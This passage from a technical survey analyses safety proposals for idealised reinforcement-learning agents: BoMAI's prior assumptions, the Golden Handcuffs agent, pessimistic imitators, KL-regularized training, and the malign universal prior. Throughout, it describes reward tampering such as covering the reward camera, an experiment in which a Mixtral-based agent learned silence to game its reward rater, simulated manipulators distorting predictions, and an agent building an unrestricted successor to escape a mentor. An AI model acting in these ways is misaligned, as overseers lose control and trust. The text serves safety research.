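This version also requires a random draw after each episode to decide whether the operator must take an amnesia-inducing drug before leaving the room. A year-late model must predict the draw before it can output the current reward. The Useless Computation Assumption is that every wrong prediction wastes at least some fixed number of steps. If a wrong prediction wastes 1,000 steps and both outcomes are equally likely, the model wastes 500 steps per episode on average. With β = 0.9, this reduces its weight by a factor of nearly 10^23. Without the assumption,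 the time penalty would give no reason to prefer the true model to the year-late one.

The No Grue Assumption, which the first draft called the Natural Prior Assumption, takes its name from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date and blue afterwards, so every emerald seen so far fits "grue" as well as it fits "green". The assumption requires that, if β is small enough, a world-model that runs noticeably different subroutines at different times or for different actions has less prior weight than one that runs only one of those subroutines throughout. Two subroutines are noticeably different if no short English sentence without conditions such as "if" and "until" approximately describes both.

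The proof needs the No Grue assumption because a model's accuracy is judged only on the actions that BoMAI or its mentor takes. A model could make perfect predictions for those actions and unrelated ones for all others. A companion assumption says that an accurate model's predictions for familiar actions can be described only as a simulation of some feature of the real world. From the two assumptions, Cohen and colleagues infer that the most probable model treats the reward as the same kind of thing for every action.

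Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior violates the No Grue Assumption, because it favours an environment that switches to hell when the agent disobeys. But the assumption is a condition on the reference machine. In a language where "grue" is a basic word, "green" has to be defined with a switch at the future date, and a reference machine built in the same way would favour grue-like models. Cohen and colleagues are therefore assuming part of what would make a reference machine natural.

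The 2020 version dropped the amnesia drug and replaced these three assumptions with the Space Requirements Assumption. This is simpler, but the new assumption must exclude every accurate model that is not benign, including those that behave oddly only for untried actions. The researcher Rohin Shah had raised a related worry that a model with its own goals could reduce its time penalty by assigning a reward of 0 to actions that do not serve those goals, without simulating the results. Cohen replied that the penalty counts only computation for actions that BoMAI takes.

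This reply is harder to make for memory, because μ needs enough cells to predict the result of every possible action. A malign model that skips the actions whose results take the most memory to predict might need fewer cells than μ, even though it also simulates part of the outside world. The assumption is plausible for the year-late model, which has to simulate both the room and the outside world, but less so for models that skip those actions.

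### Evidence from control tasks

Cohen and colleagues tested a looser version of the assumption, that modelling a larger environment takes more memory. They used the public leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard reinforcement learning tasks. For each of ten environments, they took the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median. They used the width of its largest hidden layer as a proxy for memory and the number of dimensions in the environment's state as a proxy for size.

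The widths generally rose with the number of dimensions. The smallest network was 8 wide for a pendulum with three dimensions, 24 for balancing a pole with four, and 400 for a two-legged walker with 24. But a harder course for the same walker, also with 24 dimensions, needed a width of 1,600, so difficulty mattered too.

This is weak evidence for the assumption. The networks chose actions and did not have to predict the environment, and nothing suggests that their designers tried to minimize memory use. The assumption also concerns an environment and a larger one that contains it, whereas the ten tasks are mostly unrelated. Cohen and colleagues propose testing such nested environments next and do not claim to have settled the matter.

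### Before the limit

The theorem gives no date by which BoMAI becomes unambitious. For episodes before then, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI should quickly learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, which the mentor can demonstrate repeatedly. It should learn this long before it understands the outside world well enough to make elaborate plans there.

This is reasonable for a beginner with crude models. It is less reassuring once BoMAI can represent the year-late model, which also predicts zeros after the door opens as long as nobody edits the memory. More demonstrations would not be evidence against that model.

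Christiano questioned whether the limit theorem needed a special prior. A model that leads BoMAI to tamper loses weight if its predictions then fail, so BoMAI could act on such mistakes only finitely often. Cohen answered that he wanted BoMAI to become safe without having to try something dangerous first. Cohen's aim is better, since one successful attempt at tampering could be a catastrophe. This aim also means the memory penalty is most useful in the period the theorem does not cover.

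Christiano and Wei Dai, another critic of the draft, had a further worry about this period. A short program might simulate a simple universe in which intelligent beings evolve. If the beings worked out that someone was using their output as predictions, they could predict accurately until their program had enough weight, then distort their predictions to influence our world. They could also discover fast approximations to our physics that only a much longer program could specify directly. Cohen thought that a program that only predicts should outweigh one that later distorts its predictions, but he gave the simulated beings about a one in five chance of dominating the first draft's prior.

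This exchange predates the memory penalty. Simulated beings would need memory too, so the new prior may make them less likely to come first, but nobody has shown that it does. The theorem allows them to interfere any finite number of times.

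## Golden Handcuffs, a prior widened to make the agent cautious

Golden Handcuffs, an agent that Ebtekar and Cohen proposed in April 2026, keeps AIXI's usual weights and changes only the range of rewards that the agent considers possible, whereas BoMAI's safety proof needed a prior that penalises memory. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but some environments in the agent's mixture also give a reward of −L, where L is a large number that the designer picks. Once the agent is used to high rewards, it treats anything new as risking a large loss, and when its expected value falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor.

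### How the agent chooses its actions

The designer supplies one or more mentors, which may be people or programs. At step t, the agent works as follows:

1. If a mentor is in the middle of an exploratory session, that mentor picks the action.
2. Otherwise, a new session starts with probability t^(−1/3). A randomly drawn mentor then stays in control for ln t ÷ (6(1 − γ)) steps.
3. If no session starts, the agent computes V, the highest expected value of any policy under its mixture ξ. If V is −1 or less, a mentor acts.
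4. If V is above −1, the agent takes the action that AIXI would take with the same prior.

The sessions replace self-directed exploration, which eventually destroys or cripples an agent in a dangerous world. In the fourth step, the agent plans as if it would never hand over control.

Suppose the agent has received a reward of about 0.7 per step for a long time. Its experience has ruled out environments that give −L for familiar behaviour, but not those that give −L only after something new happens. The agent now considers a new scheme that would raise its reward to 1, such as covering the camera that reads its reward. If L is one million, the agent rejects the scheme when it adds more than about a 3 in 10 million chance of receiving −L forever. In the earlier camera example, where hell gave a reward of 0, the agent rejected the scheme only if hell was at least 3/7 as likely as the prize.

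The dogmatic prior also influences the agent through fear of hell, but it gives hell a probability of 99% and has to specify which behaviour leads there. Golden Handcuffs makes hell so bad that its tiny probability under an ordinary universal prior is enough to make the agent cautious. This deliberately uses the same expected-value reasoning as Pascal's mugging.

### Stopping complexity

The proof uses stopping complexity, which Vovk and Pavlovic introduced in *Universal probability-free prediction* (2016), to measure how novel a situation is. The stopping complexity of a history h is the length of the shortest program that reads the agent's history from the beginning, one symbol at a time, and halts exactly at the end of h without reading what comes next.

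Andreev, Posobin and Shen (2017), in *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited*, compare this to telling a driver which exit to take on a long road. "The Nth exit" takes about log N bits, so the message grows with the distance. "The first exit after the first bridge" has the same length however far away the bridge is. "The last exit before the bridge" is not allowed, because the driver has to turn off before seeing the bridge.

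An event E is any condition that a program can check from the history and the agent's next action, and K(E) is the length of the shortest program that checks it. A program can read the history until E first happens and then halt, so the stopping complexity at that moment is at most K(E) plus a constant, however many steps have passed. To halt at the nth occurrence instead, the program also has to count to n, which takes slightly more than log n extra bits.

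The stopping probability M(h) is the chance that a program made of random bits halts exactly at the end of h. A program can halt only once, so these probabilities sum to at most 1 along any single history. At most 1,000 moments in the agent's life can therefore have a stopping probability of 1/1,000 or higher. This makes simple novelties rare, but they need not be meaningful, since reaching step 1,000,000 counts as one.

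### Why a simple novelty triggers a handover

The proof finds, inside any universal mixture, environments that turn into hell at exactly the moment in question.

1. Take two programs. The first generates ordinary percepts. The second reads the full history and may halt at some point.
2. Combine them into one environment. It shows the agent the first program's percepts until the second program halts, and pays −L forever after that. A fixed instruction of i bits is enough to run any such pair.
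3. Fill both programs with random bits. The first then behaves like the mixture ξ itself, and the second halts at the end of h with probability M(h).
4. After any history h, the mixture therefore gives at least 2^−i · M(h) probability to receiving −L forever from now on. This holds whatever the agent does next and however good its rewards have been.
5. Rewards are otherwise at most 1, so V is at most 1 − (L + 1) · 2^−i · M(h). If L is large enough, this is −1 or less, and a mentor takes over.

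For example, if the probability in step 4 is 2^−20, or about one in a million, the handover is certain once L reaches about 2.1 million.

The same calculation applies just after the agent has picked an action and before the next percept arrives. If the action completes a simple new event, its value is −1 or less, so the agent's own policy can't choose it while V is above −1. Putting this together with the bound on stopping complexity gives the safety guarantee. There is a constant C such that if

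L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

the agent's own policy never makes E happen for the first time. Only a mentor can do that. If E is a catastrophe and no mentor would ever cause it, the agent won't cause it either. Nobody has to write a definition of E or recognise E when it happens.

The guarantee weakens once mentors have set a precedent. The agent's own policy can bring about the nth occurrence only if n · log²(n + 1) exceeds L ÷ 2^(K(E) + C). If L is 1,000 times the required minimum, at least the first 36 occurrences must come from mentors.

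### The prior comes first, then the penalty

The proof works on every reference machine, because each has some instruction that runs the pair of programs. So for every universal prior and every event that a program can check, some finite L is large enough. But K(E) and C both depend on the machine. If their sum is 10 bits larger on a new machine, the required L is 1,024 times larger, and if it is 100 bits larger, the required L is about 10^30 times larger.

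No single L works for every universal prior. If a designer fixes L first, someone else can use Leike and Hutter's blending method to choose a prior that puts all but 1/(10L) of its weight on a world that gives a reward of 0.5 per step until E happens and 1 per step forever afterwards. The remaining weight can lower the value of E by only about 0.1, so the agent values E at roughly 0.9 or more and has a strong incentive to bring it about. The safety guarantee holds for every universal prior only if the designer chooses L after the prior is fixed.

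Choosing L also requires an upper bound on K(E). The easy way to get one is to write a program that recognises E and measure its length, but the design is most useful for catastrophes that nobody knows how to write a program to recognise. The designer then has to guess how long such a program would be on the chosen machine, and each bit by which the guess is too low halves the penalty relative to what is needed.

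### What a large penalty costs

A larger L means more handovers. If true rewards are never negative, the expected number of steps at which V is −1 or less is at most

L · ln(1/w(μ)) ÷ (1 − γ),

where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment. V can fall that low only when the mixture gives at least a 1/L chance, weighted by the discounts, to future rewards that are negative or never arrive. Each time good rewards arrive instead, the mixture has made a small forecasting error, and the total of these errors is limited by ln(1/w(μ)).

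With γ = 0.99, w(μ) = 2^−300 and L = 1,000,000, the bound is about 21 billion steps. If the true environment needs a program 10 bits longer, the bound rises by 3%. If the event to be prevented takes 10 more bits to describe, L has to be 1,024 times larger, and the bound grows by the same factor.

The safety guarantee also implies a long delay before the agent's own policy can act. A very short program can check the event "the agent takes an action", whose nth occurrence is step n. An L large enough to prevent a complicated catastrophe E therefore also keeps the agent's own policy from acting until n · log²(n + 1) exceeds 2^d, where d is the number of bits by which E is more complex than this event. The constant C cancels out.

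| Extra bits needed to describe the catastrophe, d | Steps before the agent's own policy can first act |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | About 2.4 million |
| 50 | About 700 billion |
| 100 | About 10^26 |

A program that recognises a real catastrophe would probably need far more than 100 extra bits. If L were large enough for the theorem to cover such an event, mentors would make every decision for longer than any agent will run. A smaller L might still make the agent usefully cautious, but without the guarantee.

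The second guarantee limits regret, meaning how much worse the agent does than its best mentor. For any ε above 0, the expected number of steps up to T at which some mentor would do better by at least ε grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε), so the expected share of such steps goes to 0. As with asymptotic optimality, the comparison starts from the position the agent has reached.

This guarantee is also slow to take effect. With γ = 0.99, at step one million, a mentor's exploratory session lasts about 230 steps and the agent waits only about 100 steps between sessions, so mentors are in control about 70% of the time. That share doesn't fall to about 4% until around step 10^12. The proven bound on regret also contains a term proportional to L² · T^(2/3), so multiplying L by 1,024 can delay the point at which average regret is provably small by a factor of 1,024^6, or about 10^18.

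Such results can also be proved without a universal prior. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in Markov decision processes with irreversible mistakes, an agent's regret and the number of questions it asks a mentor can both grow more slowly than time. The proof assumes that the agent can transfer what it learns between similar states. This lets the agent generalise from the mentor's help without treating every simple novelty as a possible hell, but it requires a measure of similarity that fits the world.

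### The pessimistic agent of 2020

An earlier agent, described in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), gets its caution from a different decision rule and needs no negative rewards. It ranks its world-models by their current weight and keeps the top ones until their combined weight reaches a share β of the total, for example 95%. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models.

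The agent decides whether to ask its mentor by drawing a world-model and a model of the mentor at random, according to their current weights. It asks when the mentor's value in that world exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or when that worst-case value is 0.

The safety proof again uses an environment that changes when E happens. This environment, μ_E, copies the true environment μ until E and gives a reward of 0 forever afterwards. Until E happens, the ratio of μ_E's weight to μ's stays constant. If μ_E is among the top models, any policy that causes E at once has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent picks another policy or asks the mentor. Cohen and Hutter show that the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most (1 − β) ÷ w(μ_E).

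If μ has a prior weight of 2^−300 and μ_E needs 30 more bits, this bound requires 1 − β to be below about 5 × 10^−102 for a 99% guarantee. Cohen and Hutter argue that μ's weight matters less in practice, because the mentor could act for a long time first and the updated weights could then serve as the prior. The condition on L in Golden Handcuffs doesn't include the true environment's weight. The pessimistic agent has to keep one particular model in its top set, whereas Golden Handcuffs adds up the small chances of disaster in every environment in the mixture. Golden Handcuffs also has a safety guarantee that holds with certainty and a regret bound that applies at finite times, while the pessimistic agent matches its mentor only in the limit.

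The pessimistic agent can do better than its mentor. In one example, heads gives a reward of 1 and tails a reward of 1/2, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time. It is less clear whether the agent would also outperform a person at something difficult. In a forum post also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen doubts that the agent would be especially useful at a level of pessimism that is certain to be safe.

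The same post argues that much less pessimism might be enough to prevent reward seizure. If the top models include both the signal hypothesis and a world hypothesis in which reward follows the operators' satisfaction, the agent values seizing the signal at no more than the low reward the world hypothesis predicts. The argument is plausible, but on a reference machine that strongly favours the signal hypothesis, the world hypothesis may not be in the top 95%.

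### When the same openness gives permission

A universal prior assigns non-negligible probability to things changing after any simple new event. Golden Handcuffs relies on this property to make an agent cautious. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same property can also defeat a common safety measure.

When developers train a language model to earn reward, they often penalise it for moving too far from a base model that learned to predict human text. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how much evidence, on average, the trained model's actions give that they did not come from the base model. If people would never do something terrible, staying close to a model of people should rule it out.

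Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal base model, a Bayesian learner that has a universal prior and has watched trusted people act. For each hypothesis about how these people behave, the prior contains another that makes the same predictions until some event E, then predicts that the people will follow a reward-maximising policy. The second hypothesis has a program Δ bits longer, mostly to describe E and the goal. Until E happens, the data cannot distinguish the two hypotheses, so when E happens, the base model gives at least 2^−Δ of its belief to the hypothesis that people will now maximise reward.

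The trained agent can adopt this policy after E by using about Δ bits of its lifetime limit once. If Δ is 30, a limit slightly above 30 bits does not stop it, even if no person would ever behave that way.

More training data hardly helps. It removes the simplest events from those still to come, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. The choice of reference machine matters less here than for L. If Δ is 10 bits longer on another machine, the safe limit rises by at most about 10 bits, while the required L is multiplied by 1,024.

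Both proofs add a hypothesis that matches an ordinary one until E and then differs from it. The hypothesis in Golden Handcuffs predicts a disaster in the world, so giving it a little weight makes the agent more cautious. In the imitation result, the added hypothesis predicts that people will do what the designer wants to prevent, and a little weight on it is enough to permit the agent to do the same. Whether openness to novelty makes an agent safer or more dangerous therefore depends on whether an unlikely hypothesis can stop an action or only permit one.

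To see whether this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent, starting from the open language model Mixtral, to play a teacher in a conversation. An automatic rater rewarded it for how positive the student's replies sounded. They limited the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and gave a reliable reward of 0.5. Switching to silence used most of the KL limit early on, and staying silent after that added almost no divergence.

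A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1, and a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence probably appears in fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations. A second language model judged the original Mixtral the better teacher in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agent and 89% of those with the 20-nat agent.

The experiment is good evidence that an agent can exploit a base model's tendency to keep some probability on simple behaviour. It does not test whether policies with nearly maximal reward are simple in general, because silence happened to be both simple and well rewarded in this task. Mixtral is also not an explicit Bayesian learner, and the agent was far too weak to find the catastrophic strategies that the theory describes.

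The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses about people gives it, and uses the remaining probability to ask for help. If the correct hypothesis is among the leading ones, staying close to this imitator means staying at least as close to the real people. An action they would never take has probability 0, so no reward can make the agent take it. However, the threshold for a leading hypothesis has to be below the tolerated risk times the prior weight of the truth. With a weight of 2^−300 and a risk of 1%, the threshold must be below about 5 × 10^−93. Nobody yet knows how to approximate such an imitator efficiently.

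### What the handcuffs leave open

Golden Handcuffs doesn't distinguish good novelties from bad ones. If curing a disease requires something no mentor can do, the cure is an unprecedented event, and a large enough L prevents the agent from achieving it. Bolder mentors would allow more, but the safety guarantee is only as good as the mentors. A mentor also takes over in whatever situation the agent and the other mentors have created, so it has to be safe in circumstances it would never have got into alone.

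The agent is uncomputable, like AIXI. Cohen and Hutter restricted their agent to world-models that run within given limits of time and memory, so it guards only against events that a program can recognise within similar limits. Even that version is far too slow to use. An approximation would have to preserve the small probabilities of disaster that the proof relies on, and these are easy to lose because they barely affect ordinary predictions.

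How the agent values the end of its percepts also matters. If missing probability counts as death with a value of 0, an agent whose expected value lies between −1 and 0 is still in control but would rather have its percepts end than continue. Wyeth and Hutter studied a reading in which missing probability takes the value of the worst continuation. Under that reading, the end of percepts would count as −L forever, and this preference would disappear.

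The agent might also build an unrestricted successor, which a mentor may be unable to stop even after taking over the original agent. The safety theorem covers this if a program can recognise the event "the agent has just started an unrestricted successor" from the history and the next action, and if L is large enough for that program's length. But the agent could assemble a successor from many small steps that each have a precedent. The theorem would then have to rule out the step that completes the successor, and a program that identifies that step may be much longer than one that recognises a finished successor.

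## Looking for a natural reference machine

Leike and Hutter designed the machines behind the dogmatic and indifference priors to make AIXI misbehave. People often reply that nobody would use such a machine, and that an ordinary programming language such as Python or C++ would avoid the problem. This is probably right about those two priors. But nobody has defined "ordinary" without relying on a machine chosen beforehand, and some of the problems would remain on any machine.

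### What an ordinary language would change

The inert robot gives hell a 99% probability because the designer of its prior chose that probability. In an ordinary language, a program for hell, where the world works as usual until the robot moves and the reward is then 0 forever, consists of a program for the usual world plus extra code that detects a movement and fixes the reward. If the extra code takes 50 bits, hell has about 10^−15 times the weight of the usual world, so the robot moves whenever it expects to gain more than that. A program in which moving leads to heaven is about as long, so the two possibilities roughly cancel out.

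This is a good argument if the language measures simplicity in the way we expect. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, compares two short Python programs. One prints zeros forever, and a slightly longer one prints ten zeros and then ones forever. After ten zeros, a forecaster that favours shorter Python programs therefore considers another zero more likely than a one. Neth calls universal machines that order the two programs this way "natural", and those on which the second program is shorter "gruesome". BoMAI's No Grue Assumption requires a natural machine, but Neth sees no principled reason to prefer one language's basic operations to another's.

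*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes a view of priors, held by many Bayesians, that makes this unsurprising. On this view, a prior expresses assumptions that suit only some circumstances, and no argument can justify them absolutely. Choosing Python would then mean betting that the world is simple in Python's terms.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, agree that a natural machine is hard to define, but suggest making the choice matter less by giving the forecaster everything we already know, in the extreme case all of science, before it starts. It then has so much data that its predictions hardly depend on the machine.

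This works for forecasting, but it does not fix a dogmatic agent. The hypotheses "physics holds" and "physics holds until this robot moves" fit a library of physics textbooks equally well, so reading the library does not change their relative odds.

Even for forecasting, the reply that different machines eventually agree applies only to the ideal method, which no computer can run. Neth shows that computable approximations to it do not always converge with one another. Sterkenburg gives a short proof, based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that every computable forecaster fails on some computable sequence. Each bit of the sequence is chosen so that the forecaster, given the earlier bits, assigns it a probability of at most 1/2. A program can generate the sequence by running the forecaster, so the sequence is computable, but the forecaster never learns to predict it.

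### Compiler length as a measure of contrivance

A compiler here is the extra code that one machine needs to run another machine's programs. If a machine has very short programs for bizarre environments, one might expect an ordinary machine U to need a long compiler for it. Leike and Hutter give upper bounds on the compiler lengths for their two bad machines.

| Bad machine | Bits that U needs to run it | Bits that it needs to run U |
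| --- | --- | --- |
| Indifference, for a lifetime of m steps | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic, for a policy π and a threshold ε | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |

K(U) is the length of a program for U, written for U itself.

Compiler length does show that the indifference machine is unnatural. If the agent lives for a million steps, that machine needs up to a million extra bits to run an ordinary program.

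The dogmatic machine looks much less contrived. It can run every ordinary program with 7 extra bits if ε = 0.01, and with 20 if ε is one in a million. A program that simulates the dogmatic machine on another machine must include a description of π. That description would be long for a complete housework program, but "do nothing" is one of the shortest policies. Most of the simulator's remaining length is the program for U, which has nothing to do with the dogma.

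A limit on compiler length therefore can't exclude the inert robot's prior without excluding nearly everything else. Seven bits is less than one character of text, and a Python interpreter written in C++ is far longer. By compiler length, the dogmatic machine is closer to the ordinary machine than two common programming languages are to each other, at least in one direction and probably in both.

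Compiler length also has to be measured relative to some machine. Hutter suggested accepting only machines that have a short compiler on the reference machine, and one could also require a short compiler in the other direction. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. Someone who started from the dogmatic machine would need no compiler for it, and would instead have to justify using the ordinary machine.

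### Müller's random walk

Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to avoid picking a starting point by comparing all universal machines at once. Given a string s of a million coin flips and an ordinary universal machine, "Nice", we can build a second machine, "Bad", that prints s if its program is the single bit 0, and otherwise drops a leading 1 and runs the rest of the program on Nice. The chance that random input makes Nice print s is about 2^−1,000,000, while for Bad it is at least 1/2. Both machines are universal, and the definition of universality gives no reason to prefer Nice. But simulating Nice on Bad takes one extra bit, while simulating Bad on Nice takes about a million, because the simulator must contain all of s.

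Müller used this asymmetry to define a random walk over universal machines. At each step, the current machine reads one random bit, and whatever it then does with the rest of its input defines the next machine. The walk skips any bit that would make the next machine non-universal. Contrived machines are hard to simulate, so the walk should rarely reach them.

Suppose there were only two machines, and the walk moved from the contrived one to the ordinary one with probability 1/2 and back with probability 1/1,000. In the long run it would spend about 0.2% of its time at the contrived machine. These long-run shares form a stationary distribution. If a stationary distribution existed for all universal machines, averaging their priors with its weights would give a prior that depended on no particular machine.

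Müller proved that none exists, using a chain of machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on:

1. Machine Mᵢ reads i bits. If they are all 0, it behaves like an ordinary universal machine from then on. This makes every machine in the chain universal.
2. If any of the bits is 1, Mᵢ turns into Mᵢ₊₁.
3. The walk therefore leaves the chain with probability 1/2 at M₁, 1/4 at M₂, 1/8 at M₃ and so on. A walk that starts at M₁ has a 29% chance of never leaving.
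4. The walk can get from any universal machine to any other, so sooner or later it drifts away for good. Its long-run share of time at each machine is 0.

Müller compares the chain to a computer virus, because each machine mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

Müller found a deeper obstacle, which banning such chains would not remove. We can relabel a machine's outputs, for instance by swapping every 0 and 1 it prints. If one machine simulates another, its relabelled version simulates the other's relabelled version in the same way, so the walk would have to give a machine and its relabelled version the same probability. Each universal machine has infinitely many relabelled versions, and infinitely many equal positive numbers cannot sum to 1.

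Relabelling a machine's output can greatly change how an agent acts. Suppose all rewards are 0 or 1 and we swap them in everything the machine prints. The machines simulate each other as easily as before. But if we ignore missing probability, AIXI's first action on the relabelled machine is the one a reward-minimiser would take on the original.

Some smaller collections of machines do have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, every machine switches to one fixed machine whenever a certain word appears in its input, so the walk keeps returning to that machine. If the word is ten bits long, the fixed machine gets a probability of at least 1/1,024. But somebody has to choose the word and the machine, and relabelling the collection produces another equally good one.

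Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. The theorem covers only the random walk, and his argument for the wider claim is convincing but not a proof. A criterion that ignores what the outputs stand for cannot distinguish a machine from its relabelled versions. Taking their meaning into account could separate them, for example by favouring machines on which known physics has a short description, but this would add an assumption about the world.

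### Averaging over machines and changing between them

If no machine is special, one could average over all of them, but the designer would then have to choose the weights, which leaves exactly as much freedom as choosing a machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* proves that any weighted average of universal mixtures that gives all of them positive weight (with weights that a program can approximate from below) is itself a universal mixture, and that every universal mixture is such an average. The paper calls this result a partial answer to Hutter's question about natural machines, since a better class of priors would have to restrict the weights.

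Opposite dogmas do not cancel out, because the agent's first action, which may be arbitrary, determines which one it follows afterwards. Suppose almost all the weight is split equally between two dogmatic machines with ε = 0.01. On the first, pressing anything but the left button leads to hell, and on the second, pressing anything but the right button does. If the agent presses left and gets an ordinary reward, this refutes the second machine but not the first. The agent is now about 98% sure that pressing right leads to hell, and it keeps pressing left for as long as it expects more than about 0.02 from doing so.

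The paper also lets the weights of the machines change as the system sees a dataset of many separate sequences. This could help an agent, although the paper considers only prediction. If the dataset contains records of robots that moved and came to no harm, each record lowers the dogmatic machine's relative weight by a factor of about 100, so ten records lower it by a factor of about 10^20. AIXI can't learn this from watching other robots, because its prior covers a single history in which it has never moved. The remedy assumes that the agent's life comes from the same source as the records, and it provides no evidence against a hell that begins after the longest record ends.

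*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* bounds the average extra error after a switch from one machine to another, with compilers of at most c bits. The bound is of the order of c + 4^c · η, where η measures in bits how far a trained predictor falls short of the ideal one. An ideal predictor has η = 0, so only c remains. With c = 10 and η = 0.001, the second term is already about 1,000.

This bound does not settle the question for an agent either. It averages over environments, so in a single environment of complexity K the extra error can reach the order of η · 2^K. More importantly, it limits errors in predicting the data that arrive, and the inert robot already predicts that data very well.

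### Agents inside a natural prior

Even if somebody found a natural machine, its prior might still be "malign", as Paul Christiano argued in 2016. The inhabitants of a simple simulated universe could predict our world accurately until their program had enough weight, and then distort a prediction that matters. Christiano and Wei Dai later raised the same concern about BoMAI.

Their program also needs a rule for reading its output from somewhere in their universe. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives the example of sampling one cell in Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid world, at a fixed frequency. The inhabitants would have to work out which output rules are likely and write their predictions wherever those rules might read them.

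The honest alternative is not especially short, because a program that predicts what a camera on Earth records has to specify our physics, find the camera in space and time, and extract its data.

For a pure forecaster, the harm is limited because the true program still bounds the total error. But the inhabitants can still mislead it a few times, at moments they choose. Suppose their program is 100 bits shorter than the true one. Each time they give a probability of 99.9% to something false, they lose about 10 bits relative to the true program, so they can do this about ten times before the two programs have equal weight. One such prediction might be enough to make an agent like AIXI do something irreversible.

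In the forum post *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Cohen argues that the inhabitants could not work out the output rule. They can study their own physics, but nothing they observe depends on the rule. In Cohen's example, the machine has 80 output instructions with three options each, which gives 3^80 possible rules. The inhabitants can only guess among them, and sensible beings would not put much effort into a guess they can never check.

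Christiano replies that the same difficulty affects the honest program, because only a tiny share of output rules would read a particular camera. The inhabitants can ignore rules that they cannot influence and target many others at once, for instance by building enormous structures or running unprecedented high-energy experiments. They also don't need to be very committed, since making the attempt with a probability of only 1% gives their program a penalty of just 7 bits. Christiano concedes that a camera on the early Earth has the advantage of existing sooner, in a world with less going on, but considers this minor.

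The comparison with the camera is a good answer to the claim that the inhabitants' task is impossible, but it doesn't show that they would succeed more often than the honest program. Nobody has calculated the two shares.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises another objection. The universal prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a computer program cannot run it or simulate anyone who does. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation, but a practical method would favour fast programs, and a program that contains a whole universe is very slow. If the approximation also runs the program these beings live in, their simulation of it can never catch up with their own present.

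A commenter answers that influence does not require a full simulation. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how it decides whom to trust without building a copy of the government. This is fair, but rough reasoning may not be accurate enough to produce the long run of correct predictions the inhabitants would need. The objection is strongest against practical systems that penalise slow programs, but AIXI's prior has no such penalty.

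Like most claims about AIXI, the claim that its prior is malign depends on the reference machine. By choosing the machine, a designer could put 99% of the prior's weight on the true environment, or on a universe full of manipulators. But a natural machine may be more open to manipulation than an arbitrary one. In Christiano's story, the manipulators study which models of computation other civilisations tend to use, and a machine that many civilisations would find natural is the easiest to guess.

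### What a natural machine would secure

A natural machine would be useful because it would rule out purpose-built priors. AIXI would no longer stay idle because someone had written a hell into its prior, and researchers could compare Legg–Hutter scores without worrying that someone had chosen the reference machine to favour a particular agent.

A natural reference machine would not make AIXI explore enough to be asymptotically optimal, because the theorem that AIXI stops exploring too early holds for every universal prior. It would set the odds of the hypotheses that fit all of an agent's experience but disagree about what the agent has not tried, but it would not remove those hypotheses.

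For some safety questions, those odds would have to be right to within a few bits. In the earlier camera example, a single extra bit in the program for the signal hypothesis could decide whether the robot tested its control over its own reward. Python and C++ could easily differ by more than that. Agreeing to use "some ordinary language" would therefore be enough to get the inert robot moving, but not to predict whether it would then cover the camera.
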